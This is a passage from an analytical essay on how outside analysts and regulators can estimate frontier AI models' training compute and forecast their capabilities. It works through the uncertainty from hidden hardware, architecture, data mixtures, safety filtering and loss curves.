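Here $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ is the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, $u$ is utilisation (the share of that peak the run achieves), and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so large runs typically reach 30% to 50% of the peak. The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

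The second formula starts from the model:

$$C = 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model does about two operations per parameter to process a token, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For example, the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* says that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying those by six gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

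Epoch AI prefers the second formula when it has the inputs, because that formula doesn't require guessing the utilisation. It rarely has those inputs for the leading closed models, so it has to estimate their compute from the hardware.

### A worked example

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster (set of linked chips) that trained it, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and thought the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. Epoch AI's low and high figures for chips and days are 10th and 90th percentiles. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the low peak speed below, which is the H100 chip's speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The high peak speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and about twice as fast.

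| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Length of run (days) | 90 | 165 | 1.8 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | $9 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ | 15 |

In powers of ten, the range runs from $10^{26.0}$ to $10^{27.2}$.

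All four factors are unlikely to be at their low values together, or at their high ones. Suppose that they are independent and that each pair marks the 10th and 90th percentiles, which for speed and utilisation is an assumption. The widths then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, measured in powers of ten:

$$\sqrt{0.40^2 + 0.31^2 + 0.22^2 + 0.26^2} \approx 0.61.$$

That gives an 80% range of about $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ to $7.3 \times 10^{26}$, a factor of four. The standard deviation is 0.24 orders of magnitude, and the number of chips contributes the most to it.

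This is a fairly good case for outsiders, and Epoch AI's database allows for much worse ones. It gives each entry one of three labels, each representing a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The database's guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because its training time and hardware come from secondhand reports. The top of a speculative interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom, a wider gap than the increase of about 100 times in compute that has historically separated each whole-numbered GPT from the one before.

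For individual models, Epoch AI has sometimes given only wide ranges. Its 80% ranges for training compute were $10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4o and $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4o mini. It was less sure about the reasoning models built on them, whose extra training might have added anywhere from 1% to 30% of the base model's compute.

Epoch AI can also use a model's benchmark scores to estimate the compute that would normally produce them. This doesn't help forecast an unreleased model, because the forecaster would need its scores first. Even after release, using such an estimate to study how compute affects scores is circular, and Epoch AI advises excluding entries with these estimates from such studies.

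### What later disclosures confirmed

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, later said that the compute the company needed for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster", so it trained the model across several (quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*). Counting the chips at one site could therefore have missed some of the chips used for training.

Tootoonchian also said that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" after GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 older Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If an A100 has a third of an H100's speed, the hardware formula gives between $2 \times 10^{25}$ and $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Ten times that is well within the range for GPT-4.5. But the engineers may have meant ten times the effective compute, which would make the raw figure lower.

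When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed one factor in the model's training compute, the number of GPUs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to the company, Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that the company "pre-trained" on that many, so the count may not apply to post-training. OpenAI did not disclose the length of the run, the utilisation or the numerical precision. If these three are as uncertain as they were for GPT-4.5, the highest compute estimate is six times the lowest, even for exactly 100,000 GPUs, and "more than" sets no upper limit.

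Forecasters can misjudge compute even when a number is disclosed. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) gives the correct unit in its headline, but its text describes 100,000 "server racks". Nvidia's chief executive named a type of rack that holds 72 GPUs, so anyone who relied on the text would overestimate the compute by a factor of 72.

### Chips with other work to do

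An outsider often knows a company's total stock of chips better than the share that one training run used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. If all of them had worked on a single run for 90 days, at 40% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have used about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. No company would get near this upper limit, because it would have to switch off its products and stop its research for three months.

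OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users. Most of the R&D share doesn't go to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, while the rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. They found 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. If half the ceiling goes to R&D and a tenth of that goes to final runs, those runs get about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a twentieth of the ceiling.

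But those shares are yearly averages of spending, and a single run can use a much larger share of the fleet while it lasts. During 2024, OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100 equivalents. If the growth was smooth, the company had around 200,000 in the middle of GPT-4.5's run, and the 40,000 to 100,000 in the worked example would have been between a fifth and a half of the fleet. An analyst who applied the 10% average to the fleet in July would have estimated a run several times too small.

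Estimates of Mythos's training compute also depend on a guess about how much of the company's compute went to the model. A calculation on the forum page *My picture of the present in AI* starts from 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, and gets about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. It puts each leading company's total compute in late 2025 at one to two gigawatts, so 300 megawatts is between 15% and 30% of that. Halving the 300 megawatts would halve the estimate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but that total isn't broken down by model.

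### GPT-5 and the broken pattern

Forecasters without evidence about a particular training run naturally extend the pattern of earlier ones. This went badly wrong for GPT-5. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed around $10^{27}$ FLOP to use 100 times the compute of GPT-4. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judged that GPT-5 had very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

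Before the reasoning models of September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods used to train those models made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could match it by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

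OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, because post-training a larger model requires slower, more expensive experiments and high-quality training tasks that OpenAI would first have had to build. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model and released that in August 2025.

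An outsider who counted OpenAI's chips would have had reason to doubt the default forecast. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have tied up about half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". These figures rule out the biggest version of GPT-5, but they don't suggest that it would be smaller than GPT-4.5. To predict that, an outsider would have needed to know what OpenAI had learned about post-training and how little time its managers thought they had.

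A forecaster who expected the pattern to continue would have overestimated GPT-5's compute at least threefold, using the middle of the worked range for GPT-4.5, and perhaps thirtyfold if the illustrative tenfold cut was close to what happened. The error in forecast capabilities would have been smaller, because GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks anyway. The forecaster would also have underestimated efficiency, which partly cancels the overestimate of compute. That may be one reason Pimpale and colleagues got better forecasts from release dates than from compute.

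The general trend in compute can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which compounds to about 56-fold over two and a half years. Yet most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The fivefold trend is set by the largest runs, which often didn't produce the best models.

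Epoch AI also predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training couldn't keep growing so much faster than everything else. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run supports this prediction. You's guess about timing may have been less accurate. He didn't expect a new pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP until 2027, but if the forum calculation for Mythos is about right, Anthropic finished one at least a year before that.

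### Changes to the design

The formulas count operations, but how good a model those operations produce depends on the architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. For example, a model might have eight experts of 20 billion parameters each and use one per token. Ignoring the parts that every token passes through, it has 160 billion parameters in which to store what it learns, but each token takes only as much compute as in an ordinary model of 20 billion. The $N$ in the second formula is therefore the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token.

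If this makes training $m$ times as efficient, the scaling law from the planning stage becomes

$$L(C) = E + A\,(mC)^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $m = 2$, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about 3.4%, the same as if the developer had doubled the compute. An outsider who knew $C$ exactly but used the old curve would predict too high a loss. Some changes may also alter $\alpha$, so that the gain grows with the size of the run. A single multiplier is then correct at only one scale. A developer can learn from its own trial runs whether a change alters $\alpha$.

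*How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, got roughly twice the effective compute from having a smaller share of their parameters active than GPT-4.5 plausibly did. They probably lost some of this gain by training on more text than is optimal for their size, which makes a model cheaper to run but wastes training compute, leaving a net gain of about 1.4 times. Such gains can also stop. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another forum calculation, the 2031 model gets no further gain from sparsity because it is no sparser than the 2028 one. These are informal estimates by outsiders, who cannot see how many parameters GPT-4.5 has or how many are active.

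Price is weak evidence of a model's size. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token, which probably reflects a bigger model. But price also depends on the profit margin, and customers see it only at release.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Developers make many changes besides mixture-of-experts, such as improving the training algorithm, data and post-training. An outsider who can't see these changes usually accounts for them by multiplying raw compute by an average yearly gain. Published estimates of that gain vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

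The lowest estimate, about 3x a year, is for the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed pretraining loss. It leaves out most of what post-training adds. Another estimate, about 6x with a range of 1x to 50x, is for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability across many benchmarks, so it can include post-training. The highest estimate, 16x to 60x, is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute a later model needs to match what a frontier model could already do. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is reachable, and they can train on the leader's outputs.

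The table applies each estimate to a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP one year later. The last column is for a developer that uses no more raw compute than the year before.

| Yearly gain | Effective compute of the later run (FLOP) | Rise in ECI with raw compute flat |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 6 points |
| 6x (range 1x to 50x) | $6 \times 10^{26}$ (range $10^{26}$ to $5 \times 10^{27}$) | 7 points (range 0 to 10) |
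| 16x to 60x | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ to $6 \times 10^{27}$ | 9 to 10 points |

After one year, the lowest and highest estimates for the same run differ by a factor of 20, or 1.3 powers of ten. This gap is wider than the range in the worked example for GPT-4.5. The range around the 6x estimate is wider still, at 1.7 powers of ten.

The disagreement about capabilities is much smaller, as the last column shows. It rests on the assumption that the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. If raw compute grows by a factor of $c$ each year, efficiency by a factor of $e$, and the best ECI score by 14 points, then efficiency accounts for

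$$14 \times \frac{\log e}{\log c + \log e}$$

of those points. The table uses $c = 5$. Someone who believes in faster efficiency gains must also believe that each tenfold increase in effective compute buys fewer points, because the total has to fit the same 14. When raw compute follows its trend, every row gives the same forecast. The rows separate only when a developer departs from the trend, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and then the lowest and highest are about four points apart. If the best models' compute has grown more slowly than fivefold, efficiency deserves more of the credit in every row.

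The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the compute. The standard deviation of the compute estimate for GPT-4.5, 0.24 powers of ten, corresponds to nearly three ECI points if efficiency grows 3x a year and a little over one if it grows 60x. With a speculative estimate like Epoch AI's for GPT-4, the uncertainty would be between 5 and 11 points.

The catch-up estimate is the least suitable of the three for forecasting the next frontier model, because nobody has yet reached that model's level. The other two are averages over many models and several years, but a single developer may find no improvements for months and then several at once. This may have happened with Mythos Preview, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

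### Whether the secrets matter

Buck and Anders rank architectural secrets low because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Such a small gap would be surprising if closed models depended on methods that nobody else had. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* similarly reports that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in models small enough to run on a personal computer. On this view, an outsider can learn most of what matters about closed models by studying open ones.

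Buck and Anders acknowledge that the evidence from test scores may understate how far behind open-weight developers' methods are, because these developers probably relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A company can copy much of a model's behaviour this way without learning how to build the original.

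Some evidence also suggests that methods matter among the leading developers. According to the publication Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked the other companies' efficiency improvements. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". Grok 4 alone is not conclusive evidence, since xAI may have made worse choices in post-training.

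Even if open models follow within months, that is too late for a threshold forecast. At 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag amounts to seven points, nearly as much as the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A regulator who wants to know in March whether a model will cross a threshold in June needs to learn about the method before anyone has copied it.

Open models also show outsiders mainly the methods that worked. Buck and Anders believe that OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. An outsider who expected such gains would have made forecasts that were too high, and had no successful model to copy that could have revealed the mistake.

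## Unknown training data

Anyone can inspect an open-weight model's architecture, but Buck and Anders note that even the developers of these models keep some things secret, including the data mixture (the sources, their proportions and anything filtered out). More compute tends to improve most skills together, but changing the mixture can improve or remove one skill while barely changing the model's general scores or even its loss.

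Such a change may barely affect the overall loss, which is an average over every token. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the held-out text concern computer security, and a developer adds enough security code to the training data to cut the loss on those tokens by 0.5. The overall loss then falls by only 0.005. The developer's engineers can look at the security tokens separately, but even an outsider who knew the overall loss would see almost no change.

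### Equal loss, unequal skill

When the data stays the same, loss is a good guide to skill. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters on a single body of text, FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages. They varied the models' size, architecture and length of training, and gave them six multiple-choice tests. On each test, models with the same loss scored similarly, however they had reached that loss. Each test had its own curve relating loss to score, and the curves didn't always slope in one direction. The data determines which curves a model is on, while compute and design determine how efficiently it moves along them. Lourie and colleagues warn that changing the data breaks the link between loss and skill.

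The size of the break is clearest in work by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared over 6,000 checkpoints from models with different data, architectures, sizes and training settings. For any one setup, the results roughly fit

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}.$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the loss on general text, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the loss on the correct answers to a test's questions. The two $E$s are the lowest losses a model could reach after training on that data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted numbers. Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot, but changing the model's size or the optimiser settings did not. The table shows three models with the Llama architecture and 417 million parameters, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. C4 is a filtered crawl of the web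 from 2019, and the version of The Pile used here leaves out copyrighted text.

| Training corpus | General text (average of five sets) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | MMLU (academic knowledge) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |

The first two models have the same loss on general text, but their losses on MMLU differ by more than 3. On HellaSwag, the C4 model is slightly ahead. The third model has the lowest loss on general text but isn't the best at any of the five tests, so an analyst who ranked the three by that loss would have picked the wrong one.

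Architecture made much less difference than the training corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained Mamba models, which process text quite differently from Llama models, on the same three corpora. On any one corpus, the average test losses of the two types differed by at most 0.16, compared with 0.74 between the best and worst corpora for Llama. So an outsider who knew a model's loss could forecast its skills much better by learning about its training data, but only slightly better by learning about its architecture.

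These differences in loss don't convert directly into test scores. One Mamba model's loss on a science test fell along a smooth curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Some of the MMLU gap may also come from familiarity with how exam questions are worded.

A developer can change a model's skills by changing the proportions of its training data, without adding new sources. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same web, code, mathematics and specialist sources, but in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Ge and colleagues also found public models with the same average loss but different scores on MMLU and BBH.

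They blame the average for treating every token as equally important. Their alternative gives each token a weight $w_i$ and adds up

$$C = -\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of characters in the text. They learn the weights from models whose benchmark scores they already know, then use an S-shaped curve to turn $C$ into a predicted score. With only 550 example texts, the average squared error was around 0.001, which corresponds to a typical miss of about three percentage points. But to predict their own two series, they included early checkpoints from both in the fitting data. The developer of an unreleased model has such checkpoints, and an outsider does not.

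### Testing a mixture on small models

A developer can also train small models on each candidate mixture and compare them. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds, which set a model's starting numbers and the order of its data. Some of the corpora were versions of one another with the code removed or a stricter quality filter applied. In about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that gave the higher average score on ten tests at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. The smaller run used about 2% of the larger run's compute.

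The hit rate gives a rough idea of how much a developer learns this way. If scores at the two sizes follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the chance of ranking a pair correctly is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

A rate of 80% implies a $\rho$ of about 0.81. After the small run, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or about 0.59, of its original value. So a small run would remove around two fifths of the uncertainty from the choice of data, and the rest would be shared error.

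The hit rate varied a lot between skills. On two coding tests, small models almost never answered correctly, so their scores did not help in choosing a corpus. Ranking corpora instead by the probability the models gave to the correct answer got about 80% of pairs right. This method failed on two mathematics tests. A developer might therefore learn early that a mixture will make a model better at coding without knowing whether it will also make it better at mathematics. None of the tests covered cyberattack skills.

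Lourie and colleagues are more pessimistic about small experiments that change the data, since neither loss nor small-scale test scores reliably predict what will happen in a large model. The two teams disagree less than it seems, because Magnusson and colleagues extrapolated only from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. Even over that range, they often saw one corpus overtake another as models grew. A frontier developer has to extrapolate much further, so its small runs may remove less than two fifths of the uncertainty.

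### Filtering out a dangerous skill

A developer that worries about biological weapons can remove some biology texts before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. For a third, they used a second program in the last phase to restore harmless documents that the list had caught. They repeated a small amount of data for the filtered models so that all three trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

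O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to the dangerous kind. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing scores 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version where the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as on the second version. Their scores on common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology did not noticeably fall.

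This is a difficult case for outsiders' methods. The observational method of Ruan and colleagues predicts a model's performance on a hard task from its general scores. Here the filtered and unfiltered models have about the same general scores, so the method would predict about the same knowledge of dangerous biology for both. The gap was also hard to close afterwards, even with 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

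Even an analyst who knew about the filter could not be sure of the forecast, because the filtered models could still use information they were given. In an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. A model with a search tool might therefore regain much of the knowledge the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little help. An analyst also has to know whether the threshold applies to the model alone or to the model with its tools.

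Several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said publicly by August 2025 that they filtered harmful material from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result. Outsiders can therefore expect a model to know less about the filtered subjects, but they can't tell how much less, since filtering could have removed everything about a subject or only a few hundred web pages.

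### Synthetic text and leaked test questions

Developers can add material as well as remove it, for example by having an existing model write practice problems in a field where real examples are scarce. Even the people who make such synthetic text have trouble predicting its effect. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to include false information, expecting this to suppress the dangerous knowledge further. The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the test. An outsider who learned only that a developer had added synthetic biology text could not reliably predict whether the score would rise or fall.

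Test questions can also get into the training data, by accident or otherwise. If a model would really answer a share $k$ of the questions, and it has memorised the answers to a share $c$ chosen at random, its score is

$$k + c\,(1-k).$$

With $k = 60\%$ and $c = 20\%$, the score is 68%. The extra eight points belong in a forecast of the published score, but not in a forecast of what the model can do. The developer can search its training data for the questions and correct the score for any it finds, but outsiders usually can't.

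### How much the missing mixture widens a forecast

None of these experiments measured the spread between mixtures for a frontier model, so an estimate in percentage points needs several assumptions.

For a general benchmark, three points is a reasonable estimate of the spread in scores between training corpora. In the *DataDecide* runs, scores at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to two points when only the random seed changed. If noise of that size at both scales were the only cause of wrong rankings, a hit rate of 80% would imply a spread of about three points between corpora. The true spread is smaller if the noise was usually less than two points, and larger if many of the wrong rankings came from one corpus overtaking another between the two scales.

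The three Llama models suggest a larger figure for a narrow skill. The standard deviation of their average test loss is 0.40, but for MMLU alone it is 1.59, about four times as large. In a slightly smaller set of models from the same study, the ratio is about three. MMLU covers many subjects, but it responded more to the training data than the other tests did, as a skill targeted by a developer would. Multiplying the general figure by three to four would give 9 to 12 points for a narrow skill.

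Adding these figures to an outsider's existing error bar would count some of the error twice. The best backtest by Pimpale and colleagues missed by 8.2 points, and its models came from companies with different data, so the miss already includes ordinary variation in mixtures. Removing three points for the mixture leaves $\sqrt{8.2^2 - 3^2}$, or about 7.6, for everything else. The table adds the mixture error back to this remainder, in full for the outsider and at 59% for a developer that has tested its mixture on small models. In each case the pass mark is 14 points above the median forecast, as in the Cybench example.

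| Forecaster | General benchmark: $\sigma$ | Probability of passing | Narrow skill: $\sigma$ | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, after small runs | 7.8 | 4% | 9.3 to 10.4 | 7% to 9% |
| Outside analyst | 8.2 | 4% | 11.8 to 14.2 | 12% to 16% |

Not knowing the training data mixture barely affects the outsider's forecast on a general benchmark. On a narrow skill, it makes the outsider's error bar about 30% wider than the developer's and nearly doubles the probability of a crossing. These estimates assume that the two are equally uncertain about everything else.

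A bell curve is a poor fit if the developer may have filtered the skill out of the training data altogether. The analyst can then weight the filtered and unfiltered cases by their probabilities, as with a possible break in the trend. If there is a 50% chance of an effective filter, and the model has no chance of passing with it and a 12% chance without it, the overall chance of passing is 6%. Someone at the company who knows which case applies would put the chance at either about 0% or about 12%.

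### From small models to large ones

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones regulators worry about. The largest models in a controlled comparison here, those in the filtering experiment, each took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train. Even the low end of the 80% range for GPT-4.5 is about 8,000 times that. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think it unlikely that larger models would behave differently, because size had no effect on their curves. But their main comparisons between corpora used models of around 400 million parameters, and a curve that looks stable over a short range can bend later.

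Filtering may work less well at scale. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 27 times as many tokens as the filtered models, so if a filter misses the same share of dangerous text, 27 times as much gets through. A larger model may also need fewer examples to learn a fact, and may infer missing facts from related ones. But frontier developers can build better filters than a list of terms. The experiment also tested factual knowledge in models that had not been through ordinary post-training, and answering questions about biology is very different from helping someone carry out a project.

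The corpora in these studies may also differ from one another more than leading companies' data mixtures do. C4 is a lightly cleaned web crawl from 2019, and no frontier developer would train on it alone today. If competition has led the companies to use similar blends of web text, code and mathematics, the three-point figure is too high for them. This would support Buck and Anders, who write that they don't consider secret data mixes very important. For general benchmarks, the estimate above is consistent with their view.

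Outside forecasters are much less able to predict a specific dangerous skill. Ge and colleagues got different results from identical sources by changing only the proportions, so similar sources don't guarantee similar skills. Companies also have reasons to treat dangerous subjects differently. One may remove biology texts to avoid crossing its own threshold, while another may keep them because it sells to drug companies. An open-weight model's biology score is evidence about a closed model only to the extent that the two developers filtered their data in the same way, and neither is likely to have published how it did so.

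## Unknown loss curves

Once a developer has settled its data mixture, it can accurately forecast the full-sized model's loss, sometimes when the run has barely begun. It is much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do at that loss. An outside analyst with the loss curve would know nearly as much as the developer about how far the run had progressed, but both would still be guessing about many of the model's skills.

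### Predicting the final loss

OpenAI described its own method in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Engineers trained a series of much smaller models in the same way as GPT-4 and measured each one's loss on the company's internal code, which they had kept out of training. They then fitted

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c.$$

This formula is the planning-stage scaling law written with different letters. The floor is $c$, and $b$ is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Each small model used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results from it, and the model's final loss was very close to the curve.

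The curve is flat enough to make such a long extrapolation possible. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, cutting compute by a factor of ten thousand makes the part of the loss above the floor only about 1.6 times as large. But the method works only if the developer keeps the data and training recipe the same at every size and trains enough small models to estimate three unknown numbers.

If GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, as a leak claimed, OpenAI had this forecast about ten months before it released the model. The outsider who predicted GPT-4's MMLU score in February 2023 had to guess the compute and use a curve from older models.

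### Watching the run

During the run, the developer compares the loss with the value it expected at that point. Suppose the plan was to finish at 0.80 and the model finishes at 0.79, with a floor of 0.40 and an exponent of 0.05. The same scaling law gives the gain in effective compute:

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{plan}}-E}{L_{\text{actual}}-E}\right)^{1/\alpha} = \left(\frac{0.40}{0.39}\right)^{20} \approx 1.7.$$

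A difference of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to as much as 70% more compute. Depending on the assumed growth rate of training efficiency, that corresponds to between one and three ECI points, or one to two months of normal progress. The developer may notice a loss this far below plan weeks into the run. It may notice a loss above plan just as early, and can then look for a bug, change the settings or abandon the run.

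Some runs go wrong more abruptly. The loss jumped about 20 times while Google was training the largest version of PaLM, a 2022 language model. Each time, engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. Meta's engineers restarted the training of OPT-175B, another 2022 model, at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. From outside, a data centre repeating lost work may look much like one making progress.

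An analyst who saw a single leaked loss value from the middle of a training run could mistake a healthy run for a disappointing one. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the model, towards the end of training, and the loss then falls further. To interpret the value, the analyst would need to know the learning rate schedule and which text the developer had measured the loss on.

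### From loss to test scores

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a group $P$ of problems, OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

$$-\operatorname{mean}_{P}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = B\,C^{-k},$$

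where $B$ and $k$ are positive numbers fitted to smaller models. Take $k = 0.2$ for illustration. If the left-hand side is 2 for a small model, its typical pass rate is about 14%. With 1,000 times the compute, the left-hand side falls to about 0.5 and the typical pass rate rises to about 61%.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and recorded the predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the sixth, which was the easiest.

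The excluded problems matter most for a threshold forecast, because a dangerous skill is likely to be one that small models never show. The method needs a pass rate above zero from every small model in the fit, since the logarithm of zero is undefined and a very low rate takes an enormous number of attempts to measure. Even a developer with excellent records therefore cannot fit a curve for a skill that its small models never show.

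Trends can also reverse. The GPT-4 technical report includes a test called Hindsight Neglect, which checks whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time or by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 did very well. Extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (July 2025), an earlier paper by Lourie with Hu and Cho, measured how often a model's loss predicts its performance on specific tasks. They reanalyzed results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for 46 tasks, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a task as predictable if the results lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped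 suddenly, scattered widely around a trend or showed no trend.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that small changes in the setup could alter the pattern. For example, measuring the loss on a different held-out text could change which training corpus looked best. Gadre and colleagues had been more optimistic about the same data, but they forecast an average over tasks on which small models already beat chance. Many of the errors on individual tasks cancel out in an average, so an accurate forecast of the average is little help to a regulator who cares about one task.

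The 39% is a share of these particular tasks, and the models were small, so it isn't the probability that results on a cyberattack test will be predictable for a frontier model. It can still help an analyst choose an error bar. Suppose the pass mark is 14 points above the median forecast, and assume a standard deviation of 5 points for a predictable task and 15 for any other. The probability of passing is 0.3% in the first case and about 18% in the second. Weighting these by 39% and 61% gives about 11%. A developer who knew the final loss exactly, but not whether the task was predictable, would get the same answer.

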